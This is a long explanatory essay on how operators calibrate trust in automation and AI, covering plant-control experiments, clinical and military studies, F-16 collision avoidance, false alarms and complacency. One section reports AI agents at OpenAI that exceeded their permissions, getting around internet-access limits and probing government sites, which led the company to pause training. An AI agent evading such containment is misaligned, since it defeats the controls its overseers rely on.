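This would help the hiker somewhat. If the tool switched to the right path as soon as she mentioned the storm, she would know that its advice had depended on leaving the storm out. But an answer can be wrong even if the model gives it consistently or people agree on it. Someone also has to decide which added details are reasonable to test, and Vardi and Sedoc deliberately leave "reasonable" undefined. The tests will miss any detail that nobody thinks of, such as shelter.

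A better formal model is therefore enough when people can say beforehand what they want and which outcomes matter. When they can't, the operator can still calibrate her trust on the parts of the decision that have correct answers, such as the length of a path or the probability that a shadow is a tumour, but she can't work out from an error rate, however low, whether a frail patient of 85 should have the operation.

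## What operators base their trust on

A radiologist may trust an AI system that reads scans because she has seen its results, because the manufacturer explained how it works, or because it was designed for the kind of patient she sees. Lee and See call these grounds *performance* (what the system does), *process* (how it works) and *purpose* (what its designers built it for). A ground supports warranted trust only if it tracks trustworthiness, meaning that the operator would probably have learned something different if the system were worse.

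### Performance, process and purpose

A system's past performance is the most direct evidence of its trustworthiness, but only for cases like those it has already handled, and only if operators find out whether its outputs were right. Even then, they may not use that information well. Vinas, Blanco and Matute found in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* that physicians struggle to learn from evidence that contradicts an AI's suggestions.

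Knowing how a system works can help operators predict what it will do in cases nobody has tested. For example, a radiologist who knows that an AI reader never sees a patient's earlier images can predict that it will flag old scars that have not changed in years, even if she has never seen it do so. This works only if her understanding of the system is correct, and with modern AI that understanding often comes from a second program that produces an explanation after the system has made its decision.

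Such an explanation can be *faithful*, meaning it reflects what the model did, or *aligned*, meaning it matches what a human expert would expect, or both. *Is Ignorance Bliss?* (2023) compared how much each property affected people's trust. In the medical part of the study, doctors tended to trust aligned explanations. Students without medical training tended to trust faithful ones, though that result was not always statistically significant. One student who could not tell whether the highlighted part of the lungs was the right one relied on the faithfulness score.

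The doctors' approach is partly reasonable, since a model that relies on the diseased part of a lung is more promising than one that relies on the label in the corner of the X-ray. But if the explanation is unfaithful, it may highlight the lung when the model relied on the label. Doctors who judge by alignment will also trust a system more when its explanation matches a mistaken belief of theirs.

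Knowing a system's purpose is most useful for recognizing when not to trust it. If designers built an AI reader to screen women without symptoms, a radiologist has little reason to trust it with a patient who has found a lump. But a system can also do badly at the job it was built for, as Google's AI did when it recalled too many women at the London screening sites.

### Trust and self-confidence in a simulated plant

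In the classic experiments on how trust forms, people operated a simulated pasteurisation plant, which has to heat a liquid enough to kill germs without spoiling it. John Lee, who later wrote the review with See, ran four of these experiments for his doctorate under Neville Moray. *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) describes a plant with three automatic controllers. Operators could leave each one on or take over by hand, and they rated their trust in the controllers and their confidence in controlling the plant themselves.

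In the first experiment, Lee introduced some faults that passed and others that continued. The effect of a fault on trust was spread over several trials. Lee and Moray described this with an equation they called a trust transfer function, which shows how trust responds over time to events in the plant. If trust generally lags like this, it will be somewhat out of date just after a system becomes better or worse.

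In the second experiment, whether operators used the automation depended on their self-confidence as well as their trust. They tended to choose automatic control when they trusted the controller more than they trusted themselves, and manual control when their self-confidence was higher. For example, if two operators both rate their trust in a controller at six out of ten, one who rates her own skill at eight would probably take over by hand, while one who rates his at four would probably leave the controller on. This may be one reason why Patton and Wickens found that trust ratings predict little of the difference in use between people.

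Lee's model combined trust, self-confidence and a fixed bias for each person towards manual or automatic control. It accounted for 60.9% to 86.5% of the variation in the use of the three controllers. The fit is impressive, but part of it may only reflect that people tend to carry on with what they are doing, because models of this type also use earlier values to predict later ones. A third experiment with different faults gave similar results, and the fixed biases corresponded to people's general attitudes to automation.

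Operators can sensibly decide who should do a job by comparing themselves with the machine, but they need to judge both accurately. Suppose an automatic controller makes the right adjustment 90% of the time and the operator knows this, so her trust is calibrated. She thinks she gets 95% right by hand, but the true figure is 85%. She will take over and do worse than the machine. Calibrated trust therefore isn't enough for good reliance if the operator misjudges her own ability. In many jobs, operators get even less feedback on their own errors than on the system's.

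The two experiments in *Trust in automation Part II* (Muir and Moray, 1996) used a similar simulated plant. Trust depended mainly on how competent the operators thought the automation was, so in this setting operators did base their trust on performance. They used the automation when they trusted it and did the task by hand when they distrusted it. The more they trusted it, the less they monitored it, which fits Lee's fourth experiment, where operators watched distrusted automation more often.

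Muir and Moray found a high correlation between trust and use, but the review by Patton and Wickens did not. Operators in Muir and Moray's plant probably found it unusually easy to act on their trust, because they had one process to run and could switch modes freely. The army aviators in the study by Ranes and colleagues had to divide their attention among four tasks.

The experiments also tested Muir's prediction that operators would first see that a machine was predictable, then conclude that it was dependable, and finally have faith that it would cope with situations they had not yet seen. According to *Revisiting Trust in Machines*, the results suggested the opposite order, with faith coming first. If so, new operators start with a belief they cannot yet have evidence for, and they have to correct it through experience.

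However, the finding has not held up well. Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting human-machine trust*, repeated the procedure with undergraduates (the first author is a different Lee). Dependability, not faith, best predicted their overall trust. Participants in both studies had only just learned to run an imaginary plant, so neither study is strong evidence about operators who have spent years running a real one.

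A larger body of evidence also suggests that the machine's own characteristics matter. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Influencing the Development of Trust in Automation* (Schaefer et al., 2016) combined 164 comparisons between groups or conditions from 30 studies and 63 correlations from 16 studies. Differences between groups are in standard deviations.

| Factors | Difference in trust | Correlation with trust |
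|---|---|---|
| All | 0.48 | 0.34 |
| Related to the automation | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| Related to the person | 0.49 | 0.16 |

The correlation of 0.41 corresponds to about 17% of the variation in trust, and the correlation of 0.16 to less than 3%. In the group comparisons, though, personal factors had nearly as large an effect as the automation, so it is unclear how much the person matters. Schaefer and colleagues could not estimate the effect of the surroundings, such as the team or the organisation, because there were too few studies of it.

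Laboratory studies have found that people trust automation more when it is reliable and rarely raises false alarms, but also when it has human-like features. An unreliable system can have a friendly voice, so the link between trust and the automation's characteristics does not show that people trust systems according to how trustworthy they are.

### What clinicians and officers go by

The operators in the simulated plants could watch the automation succeed or fail, but a clinician new to an AI system usually has only a description and other people's opinions to judge it by. In *Social signals dominate clinician trust in medical AI*, Ríos-Díaz (2026) asked 275 Spanish healthcare professionals to rate 16 short scenarios. The scenarios varied three facts about outcomes (the AI's accuracy, the timing of the intervention and the patient's prognosis) and five about process (a familiar interface,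 explainability, agreement within the team, supervision and personalisation).

A familiar interface had the largest effect on trust, with a coefficient of 0.71, followed by team consensus at 0.64 and explainability at 0.63. The coefficient for stated accuracy was 0.10. Respondents' demographics predicted very little of how trusting they were to begin with.

Ríos-Díaz also reports that the process facts made up 80.3% of the total effect. That number overstates the contrast, because there were five process facts and only three outcome facts. On average, a process fact still had about two and a half times the effect of an outcome fact.

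Clinicians may still care about accuracy despite its small coefficient. The coefficient depends on the range of accuracy a study covers, since a change from 90% to 92% should matter less than a change from 60% to 95%. Clinicians also have good reason to discount a stated figure, because accuracy measured elsewhere may not hold in their own hospital, whereas a team that agrees about a tool may have tried it there. The main limitation is that respondents rated vignettes, without using an AI system or having a patient at risk, and what people say about their trust is a poor guide to how they rely on a system.

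Clinicians who are asked directly what matters to them give a different answer. In *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction* (2025), they were most likely to call safety and performance important. In *Towards HCXAI*, Cadena-Yanez, Bernardini and Gómez interviewed six healthcare professionals and surveyed 41, who ranked clinical validation and algorithmic bias above explainability as reasons for trust. Different people answered different questions in these studies, so the results do not strictly conflict. But it is plausible that clinicians sincerely believe they go by performance and are influenced by other things when they judge a particular case.

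"Explainability" can also have a less technical meaning. In *Investigating Context in How Clinicians Make Sense of AI*, Mingels and Penders (2026) reanalysed interviews from 2024 with eight clinicians and eight AI experts in the Netherlands. The experts focused on technical characteristics and performance figures. The clinicians wanted to know how to use an output in their work and what to do next, and some experimented with the systems to see how they behaved.

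*What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) describes a similar mismatch in the development of an AI system that predicts infants' risk of cerebral palsy. The developers had assumed that clinicians would demand detailed explanations, but it was the developers who wanted them, because they felt responsible for whether the predictions were correct. The clinicians looked at a graph of the system's predictions over five-second windows and weighed it with everything else they knew. In one case, they considered the system's prediction of a 76% risk but concluded that the infant's risk was low.

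In military use, trust depends on purpose and oversight as well as performance. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) reports a survey experiment with nearly 100 senior officers at two US war colleges. Each officer read nine randomised scenarios about a war in which US forces use a new AI technology, and rated their trust in working with it from 1 to 5. The scenarios varied nine attributes of the technology, including its precision, its effects on civilians and the oversight of its use.

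The officers trusted the technology more when it was precise, when it had a non-lethal task such as gathering intelligence, and when humans supervised it. They also trusted it more when it protected civilians and friendly forces, contributed to the mission and complied with international law. Legality still affected their trust even when the technology contributed more to the mission. One officer wanted more than 95% precision from a strike system with no human to hold accountable, which suggests that supervision and precision can partly substitute for each other.

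Some of these ratings may reflect approval of a weapon rather than an expectation that it will work, since complying with international law does not make a missile more accurate. But trust, as Lee and See define it, depends on the operator's goals. If an officer's goals include fighting lawfully, a precise but unlawful weapon will not achieve them.

Lushenko repeated the experiment with nearly 500 officer cadets, who were more trusting than the senior officers and more willing to accept a less accurate system, particularly if it contributed a lot to the mission. Neither group is a representative sample, and all the wars were hypothetical.

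### A system that takes the controls of an F-16

Fighter pilots sometimes fly undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are disoriented or have passed out from the forces of a hard turn. According to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, such crashes account for 75% of F-16 fatalities. Earlier F-16s had a system that warned the pilot to pull up. A pilot who flew with it recalls on the website Fighter Sweep that the warnings usually came late or at very low altitude, and that some were false. An unconscious pilot also cannot respond to a warning.

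When the newer system, Auto-GCAS, detects an imminent collision with the ground, it takes control of the aircraft, levels the wings and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of gravity. It returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. Two chevrons on the pilot's display move towards each other as the aircraft nears the point at which the system would act.

Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, list the priorities of Auto-GCAS's designers in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. Ranking the system's main purpose last makes sense because pilots can switch Auto-GCAS off, and it can prevent collisions only while it is on.

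Even a low rate of needless activations could have led pilots to do that, because real emergencies are rare. Suppose one flight in 50,000 would end in a crash without the system, and the system pulls up needlessly on one flight in 1,000. Pilots would then experience 50 needless activations for every rescue, some of them in the middle of a fight.

The designers therefore had to find out when a pull-up stops being a nuisance. Test pilots flew towards terrain in various conditions and pulled up when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which showed whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The researchers measured time to impact, whereas earlier work had used height above the ground.

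The results defined a "nuisance budget", the time between the moment when pilots no longer consider a pull-up premature and the last moment when the hardest possible pull-up would just clear the ground. Acting within that window is late enough not to annoy the pilot and early enough to save the aircraft.

Lyons and colleagues interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms, and next because of the reliability they had seen in testing. They said the chevrons helped them anticipate what the system would do, and they liked the manoeuvre because it matched their training.

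That kind of familiarity is a better ground for trust than familiarity with a screen. A pilot who has practised this pull-up many times can judge that it is the right one, but a clinician cannot tell whether a diagnosis is correct from knowing where the buttons are. However, the interviews cannot show how much each factor contributed. They were also not fully independent, since one of the authors, Mark Skoog, managed the project at NASA.

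Most pilots will never test the system or need it in an emergency, so they have to learn about its performance from others, partly through documented rescues. The laboratory counts 11 aircraft and 12 pilots saved since September 2014, while *Auto GCAS*, a page by the manufacturer Lockheed Martin, lists 12 rescues and 13 pilots. In Space Daily's *NASA Supported Collision Avoidance System Saves Unconscious F-16 Pilot*, an instructor and his foreign student describe meeting the engineers in 2016, and both say that one of them would have died without the system.

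A dozen rescues is weak evidence about the success rate. Even if the system had never failed in a real emergency, 12 successes out of 12 would be compatible with a failure rate as high as 22%, by the same 5% standard as the rule of three. The often-quoted figure of 98% is a design target, based on the share of past accidents that the system should have prevented. But a pilot can decide to leave the system on without knowing whether it works 98% or 80% of the time, because an unconscious pilot heading for the ground has no alternative. It matters more that the system does no harm on all the other flights, and the tests and the pilots' daily experience provide far more evidence about that.

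A pilot who planned to rely on the system while awake would face a different decision. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who believe it will always save them may fly more aggressively, and that the chevrons could help them do so by showing how close they are to the limit. The same evidence justifies leaving the system on as a last resort but not using it to fly closer to the ground.

### Trusting on someone else's word

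An F-16 pilot who relies on the work of test pilots is trusting other people as well as a machine, and so is a clinician who adopts a tool because her team likes it. *Trust in AI-assisted Decision Making* (Vereschak, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with seven AI practitioners and seven people affected by AI-assisted decisions, which suggested that, in general, other people influence trust in AI more than the system's features do. None of the 14 was interviewed as an operator, but the Spanish results on team consensus are consistent with this finding.

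Few clinicians could validate every tool alone, so they can reasonably rely on evidence that other people hold, as lift passengers do. A colleague's opinion of a machine does not change how well it works, but it is sensible to rely on her judgement, or the hospital's, if that judgement would have been different for a worse system.

A colleague's endorsement is evidence that a tool is good only if she recommends good tools more often than bad ones, so a colleague who recommends everything provides no evidence. Suppose half of the available tools are good, and a colleague who tries them recommends 80% of the good ones and 30% of the bad ones. Her recommendation raises the chance that a tool is good from 50% to 73%. If two equally accurate colleagues try it independently and also recommend it, the chance rises to 95%. If they only repeat what she said, it stays at 73%, even though the team appears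 unanimous.

A team's consensus can therefore be strong evidence or almost none, and a clinician often has to ask what it is based on to know which. A vignette that says only that the team agrees does not give respondents this information, so the Spanish study cannot show whether they gave consensus too much weight.

Institutions can have the same problem on a larger scale. The clinicians in the study by Mingels and Penders largely left trust and accountability to institutional structures, but they reported limited legal and organisational support for dealing with errors or uncertainty. This lack of support is a flaw in the division of labour, because daily users are often the first to see a system go wrong. If they have nowhere to report an error, or nobody acts on the report, the hospital will still approve the system while it gets worse, and each clinician may assume that somebody else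 is checking it.

Balis and O'Neill (2022) argue in *Trust in AI*, a report for the British defence institute RUSI, that the organisation around military AI is the most difficult part of building appropriate trust, and arguably the most critical. Commanders need to understand a system well enough to challenge it, and the command structure has to change so that they can. In a hospital, the equivalent would be for clinicians to know who tested the AI that reads scans, on which patients and how recently, and whom to tell when it misses a tumour.

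## How errors and false alarms wear trust down

A clinician who finds that an AI reader missed a tumour has to decide how much less to trust it. One error can be strong evidence that the system is unreliable or almost none, depending on the kind of error and how many cases the system got right before it. In experiments, people often lose more trust than the evidence warrants.

### A model that people abandoned although it beat them

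*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments on how people react when they see a statistical model make mistakes. In the first, 361 people played the part of a business school admissions officer. They read the applications of past students and predicted, as a percentile, how well each had done compared with classmates.

Some participants made 15 practice forecasts and learned the true results. Others watched the model make 15 forecasts, a third group saw both their own and the model's, and a control group had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten new students, earning a dollar for each forecast within five percentiles of the truth.

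The model was the better choice in every condition of all five experiments. In the first, it would have earned participants $1.78 on average, against $1.38 for their own forecasts. In two that used a different task, ranking American states by airline passengers, people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Across the five experiments, 83% of those who saw both the model's forecasts and the human ones saw the model do better. In three of the four experiments that also had groups who never saw the model perform, even the people who had seen it do better were significantly less likely than those groups to choose it.

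Seeing their own errors affected participants much less. In the first experiment, confidence in the model, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 3.04 in the control group and 2.49 among people who had watched only the model. Confidence in their own forecasts was 2.70 in the control group and 2.47 among people who had seen only their own results, but this difference was not statistically significant.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. The experimenters had introduced the model as sophisticated, but its practice forecasts were off by about 23 percentiles on average. Guessing the 50th percentile for every student would give an average error of about 25 if the students were spread evenly across the percentiles. Participants who judged the model poor were therefore right, but they were mistaken to prefer their own forecasts, which were off by almost 27.

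A moderate loss of confidence in the model was enough to change the decision, because most people who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human. Self-confidence also affected the choice, as it did in Lee's simulated plant. When the experimenters paid for any forecast within 20 percentiles, participants became more confident in themselves and chose the model less often, although their confidence in the model was about the same.

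### People often start out trusting algorithms

Logg and colleagues (2019) found, apparently to the contrary, that people gave more weight to advice when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. The two results are compatible, because Logg's participants had not seen the algorithm make mistakes. The control group in Dietvorst and colleagues' first experiment hadn't either, and its members were more confident in the model than in themselves.

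The task also matters. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* (2025) describes a meta-analysis of 163 studies with more than 80,000 participants. People tended to prefer AI when they thought it was more capable than a human and that the task didn't need personal treatment, as in forecasting stock trends. If either condition failed, they tended to prefer a human, which may be why patients often want a doctor to judge a skin cancer even when an AI is more accurate. An error that people notice probably makes the AI seem less capable, and so makes them less likely to prefer it, though the meta-analysis compared preferences between contexts and did not track reactions to errors.

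People can also reject good advice when they can check it. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the general public with members of the US Military Academy at West Point on rounds easy enough for participants to confirm the answer by eye. The public rejected correct advice at a rate of 45.1% and the West Point group at 44.4%, and both groups did this more often than they accepted wrong advice. The paper calls these rejections "algorithm aversion", but the rates alone do not show that people would have listened to a human adviser.

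### Why errors on easy cases cost more trust

An AI reader that misses an obvious tumour will probably lose more of a radiologist's trust than one that misses a faint shadow. Madhavan, Wiegmann and Lacson (2006) found this pattern in a visual search task, where people trusted an aid less if it failed on targets they could easily spot themselves.

One reason is that operators notice such errors. The radiologist sees at once that the system missed the obvious tumour, but if it misses a faint one, she may miss it too and never find out.

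An error on an easy case can also be stronger evidence that something is wrong than an error on a hard one. Suppose a sound AI reader misses one obvious tumour in 1,000 and a faulty one misses one in 20. If the radiologist starts out 90% sure that a new reader is sound, seeing it miss one obvious tumour should lower her confidence to about 15%. If a sound reader misses 10% of faint tumours and a faulty one misses 20%, seeing it miss one faint tumour should lower her confidence only to about 82%.

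These numbers are based on the assumption that a reader which fails on easy cases is faulty in general. That is fair for a human colleague, since radiologists mostly find the same images easy. But software may fail on an image that any radiologist could read, perhaps because of an unusual implant, and still be excellent at finding faint tumours. The radiologist should then lose trust in it for images with implants and keep most of her trust for the rest, which she can do only if she knows why it failed.

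Dzindolet and colleagues (2003) tested whether people trust an automated aid more when they know why it might err. Participants used an aid to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs. At first they considered the aid trustworthy, but after seeing it make errors they distrusted even reliable aids, unless the experimenters had explained why errors might occur. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve the trust.

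### False alarms, misses and the attention they take

A person can have good reason to trust a device when it is silent but distrust its alarms, as the screening test in which 16% of alarms were true showed. False alarms should make an operator slower to act on an alarm, and misses should make her keep watching when there is no alarm. If she knows which kind of error the device makes, she has reason to change only the habit that error affects.

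Early results roughly fitted this account. In *Automation Reliability in Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Control*, Dixon and Wickens (2006) ran two experiments, with 32 and 24 participants, who flew a simulated drone, searched for targets and watched for system failures with an automated aid. The aid's false alarms were associated with worse handling of system failures, and its misses with worse performance on the other tasks. Dixon and Wickens concluded that the two effects were relatively independent.

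A more sensitive experiment found that false alarms do both kinds of damage. Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, asked 32 students to keep a moving target centred with a joystick while monitoring a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. A system failure occurred in half of the 80 trials. Some students had no aid, and the others had one of three aids that announced failures aloud.

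| Aid | Alarms that were true | Silences that were right | Average time to respond to a real failure after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s |
| Perfect | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 0.41 s |
| Prone to false alarms | 40 of 72 | 8 of 8 | 1.69 s |
| Prone to misses | 8 of 8 | 40 of 72 | 0.37 s |

(The time for students without an aid comes from the corresponding trials.)

The two imperfect aids were each right in 60% of trials, and the students knew which kind of error to expect. Students with the miss-prone aid responded to its alarms as fast as those with the perfect aid, which was sensible because its alarms were always true. Students with the aid prone to false alarms took almost twice as long to respond to a failure as people who had no aid. They still agreed with 93% of its true alarms, so they were probably checking the gauge before they answered.

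That check was reasonable, since only 56% of the alarms were true. But these students also did badly at the joystick task while the aid was silent. The aid never missed a problem, so they could safely have ignored the gauge at those times, but they had lost trust in the aid's silence.

Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms may damage trust in the whole device because they are easy to notice. An operator who checks the gauge learns at once that an alarm was false, but she may discover a miss late or never. The constant interruptions may also have drawn the students' attention to the gauge.

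*Automation error bias, trust, and dependence behaviors* (Jackson, Sato and colleagues, 2026) supports the noticeability explanation. In the experiment, false alarms and misses were made equally noticeable to 68 people using a collision-avoidance aid for drones, and both kinds of error lowered trust by similar amounts. Participants appropriately followed alarms more often when the aid was prone to misses, and relied on its silence more often when it was prone to false alarms.

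Yamani (2025), one of the researchers, reports in the slides *The Interacting Roles of Attention Allocation and Trust* that the unreliable aids were right 70% of the time and that trust grew during the experiment only with a perfect aid. Differences in trust helped to explain how people responded to alarms but not how they responded to silence. So a manager may learn little from trust ratings about whether operators are still watching a quiet system. Yamani also calls error rates of about 30% unrealistically high, and people may react differently to a device that is wrong once a month.

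### Alerts that doctors override

Doctors dismiss most of the warnings that hospital software gives them about allergies, drug interactions and duplicate prescriptions. Nanji and colleagues (2018), in *Medication-related clinical decision support alert overrides in inpatients*, found that staff at one hospital overrode about 73% of such alerts. Reviewers judged about 60% of the overrides appropriate. So a high override rate can mean that doctors are correctly ignoring bad alerts, but it can also hide the alerts they should have followed.

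Sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, is harder to judge because it develops quickly and early treatment matters. Many American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which came with their patient-record software and calculated a risk score for each patient. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Patients developed sepsis in 2,552 of those stays, about 7%.

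The model scored 0.63 at telling sepsis patients from others, not far above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Its developer had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold the researchers examined, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed 67% of sepsis cases. Sepsis occurred in about 7% of all stays, about 12% of those with an alert and about 5% of those without one.

A doctor who learned to give little weight to these alerts, or to their absence, would have been roughly right. The model was occasionally useful, because it flagged 183 sepsis patients who had not received antibiotics in time. But finding them meant sorting through nearly 7,000 flagged hospital stays, and false alerts take time away from other patients.

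STAT reported in 2022 that Epic was overhauling the model. The company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins and made the model depend less on doctors' orders for antibiotics. It also recommended that hospitals train the model on their own patients before using it.

The change concerning antibiotics matters because a doctor who orders them may already suspect sepsis. If she does, an alert based on her order gives her no new information, even if including the order improves the model's score. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) found that the older model did no better than guessing on predictions made before clinicians had acted on a suspicion of sepsis.

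Improving the alerts is not enough to make doctors pay attention to them again. A doctor who has dismissed hundreds of sepsis alerts cannot tell from the screen that a new model produced the latest one, which has the same name. Her distrust was justified when she formed it, but it would be out of date if the new model worked well in her hospital. To find out, she would need results from her hospital since the change.

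### Controllers who heard false alarms and still responded

This loss of response is usually called the "cry wolf" effect, after the fable of the shepherd boy whose neighbours stopped coming. Air traffic control seems a likely place to find it, because software there warns controllers when it predicts that two aircraft will come too close, and many of the warnings are unnecessary. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, used how long alerts lasted and how controllers responded to estimate that 62% of conflict alerts at en-route centres, which handle traffic between airports, were nuisances. For low-altitude warnings, the estimate was 91%.

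Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, examined records of 495 conflict alerts from live operations for a "cry wolf" effect, in which false alarms lead people to ignore later alerts. Overall, 45% of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that received no response. Without the researchers' further analysis, this pattern would have looked like a cry wolf effect.

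But they found no evidence that the ignored alerts were true, or that controllers at those centres responded more slowly. The conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, also reports that true alerts did not lead to more losses of safe separation at the facilities with more false alerts. Controllers had often redirected an aircraft before the alert sounded.

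Controllers can do this because they watch the traffic themselves and use the alert as a backup, so they can usually tell a false alert from a true one without much extra work. The students in the laboratory had a gauge that was hard to read, and a doctor with a sepsis alert may need to order tests and wait. Under the checking rule, false alarms do less damage where the operator can check each one quickly and easily. An operator with independent information also doesn't have to rely entirely on her trust in the alarm when she responds to a real emergency.

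The exception in the controllers' data fits this explanation. When two flight paths were harder to visualise, controllers relied more on the absence of an alert and complied less with the alerts they did get. Their own picture of the traffic was weaker in those cases. Wickens and colleagues suggest improving the alerts for such cases, but see no need to change the software substantially.

Five facilities is a small sample for comparing rates of false alerts, so the comparison could have missed a modest effect. The rate of false alerts can also be far higher than in this sample. *The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms* (2024) examined 315 conflict alerts from 11 months in West African upper airspace and found that 313 were false. Controllers there had other tools for anticipating conflicts, but two true alerts in 11 months gave them almost no practice in responding to real ones.

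Researchers also disagree about what to do. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that most of the alerts it examined received no response, and recommended changing both the software and the way it presents alerts. There is a case for reducing false alerts even if they never lead controllers to ignore true ones, because they are still distracting.

### How much trust one error should cost

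After *n* similar cases without an error, the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 3/*n* on the error rate. With the earlier costs, checking was worthwhile above an error rate of 0.5%, so an operator could stop checking after 600 clean cases. If there is one error in the *n* cases, the bound is about 4.7/*n*.

If the next case is an error, her upper bound rises from 0.5% to about 0.8%, and she should start checking again. If every case after that is clean, she can stop checking once she has seen about 950 cases in total. A colleague who had 1,000 clean cases before the same error has an upper bound of only 0.47%, so she can carry on without checking.

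This assumes that the system and the cases stay the same. If the error came just after an update, the colleague should check as well.

Distrust can outlast the fault that caused it, because an operator who trusts a system too little may stop looking at its output and never see that it has improved. By contrast, an operator who trusts it too much keeps using it and will eventually encounter its errors, if they are visible. A distrustful operator can still notice improvement by making her own decision first and then comparing it with the system's. This takes extra time, but she can do it for a sample of cases and without acting on the system's advice.

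People may also expect a faulty algorithm to stay faulty. In seven experiments, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that consumers tended to avoid algorithmic advice because they assumed, often wrongly, that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Telling people that an algorithm could learn made them less likely to avoid its advice. But the claim has to be true of the system, and the AI at the London screening sites, for example, did not correct its own threshold.

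### When someone else catches the mistake

Organisations often respond to errors by adding a second system to catch them. Protecting the outcome this way does not necessarily protect trust. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect on trust with 157 people who played students planning their courses with a human adviser.

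In half of the conditions, the adviser overlooked an invalid course choice. Depending on the condition, the adviser later found the problem in a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the plan, or received an automatic warning from the AI. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule, and none could check the choices independently.

The adviser's error did no lasting harm, but it lowered participants' trust in the adviser and their willingness to use that adviser again. Participants did not trust the AI more for catching the error. Whether the adviser had asked for the AI's help or the warning was automatic made no significant difference.

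Blaming the adviser was reasonable, because an error is evidence about the person who made it even if someone else corrects it. Giving the AI little credit was also defensible, because it had caught only one error, which a simple rule-checker could have caught too. The combination of adviser and AI arguably deserved more trust, because it had just shown that it could recover from a mistake, but the results for it were mixed.

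The study is limited because the AI was never wrong, each participant saw only one session, and the sample was too small to rule out modest differences between the arrangements. Its participants also received advice, as patients do, whereas an operator who watches an AI catch errors every day could learn much more about it. Kim and colleagues cite Han and Ko (2025), who found that trust fell sharply after an obvious error and partly recovered through later corrections. This suggests that rebuilding trust takes a series of good results.

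### A developer that withdrew its reliance

In September 2026 OpenAI restricted its most capable models after AI agents had exceeded their permissions. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that the company stopped the training run in which an agent had got around limits on its internet access. It also paused other training and testing of these models, and their use with tools. News reports differ on which incident prompted the pause. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026) adds that the company shelved the release of a newer model, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in tests.

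OpenAI had been relying on its restrictions to contain the agents, and the incidents were evidence that the restrictions could fail. Under the checking rule, a few failures among a very large number of runs can justify a pause, even if most runs would have gone well. The possible loss was large, and the runs were not independent. One agent's way around a restriction may work for others, so a small number of failures does not reliably indicate a low error rate.

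OpenAI could accept a delay instead of switching to something less accurate, unlike the people who dropped the forecasting model for their own worse forecasts. The pause also applied only to the company's most capable models.

The Associated Press (2026) reports in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...* that OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. This makes its withdrawal of trust conditional, as warranted trust requires, but the condition does not specify what evidence would make OpenAI confident. A few weeks without incidents during the pause would not be enough, since agents that are not running cannot break rules. The company would need to test the new safeguards against the kind of behaviour that got past the old ones.

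## How checking lapses when a system is usually right

OpenAI withdrew its reliance after failures it could see. When a system rarely fails, its operators have few errors to react to, and over months of correct output they tend to check less and less. Some of that is sensible, since fewer checks are needed under the checking rule as the error rate falls. But the habit of checking less can easily spread to cases that still need a check.

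### How one skipped check leads to the next

Suppose a radiologist rereads examinations that an AI reader has tagged as normal. The tag is wrong in 3 cases out of 1,000, and she catches 60% of the wrong tags, so on average she finds one error for every 556 examinations she rereads. There is about a 70% chance that she will find no errors in her next 200 checks.

If she then skips a check, she will almost certainly see no bad result. Even if the tag was wrong, she may not hear about the missed tumour for years. As far as she can tell, skipping a check usually leads to the same result as completing it and saves time, so she becomes a little more willing to skip the next one.

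The same thing can happen with the cases that deserve a check. If the tag is wrong on 2.1% of poor images, rereading them is well worth her time at the costs used earlier. Yet if she rereads 100 of them, there is still a 28% chance that she will find no error, so she may not learn from her own experience that the poor images are different.

Meanwhile, her attention moves to other work. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) quotes an email from Jon McNeill, then Tesla's president, who had been testing Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system. He wrote that he had become so comfortable with it that he drove past his exits while absorbed in emails and calls, though he knew this was not a recommended use.

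In *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) argue that complacency and automation bias both depend on attention. Complacency here means monitoring an automated task so little that one misses failures. It occurs when operators also have manual tasks, which compete with the automated one for their attention. Experts show it as well as beginners, and simple practice does not remove it. In automation bias, an operator who follows a wrong recommendation may never have looked at the information that contradicts it, or may have looked without taking it in.

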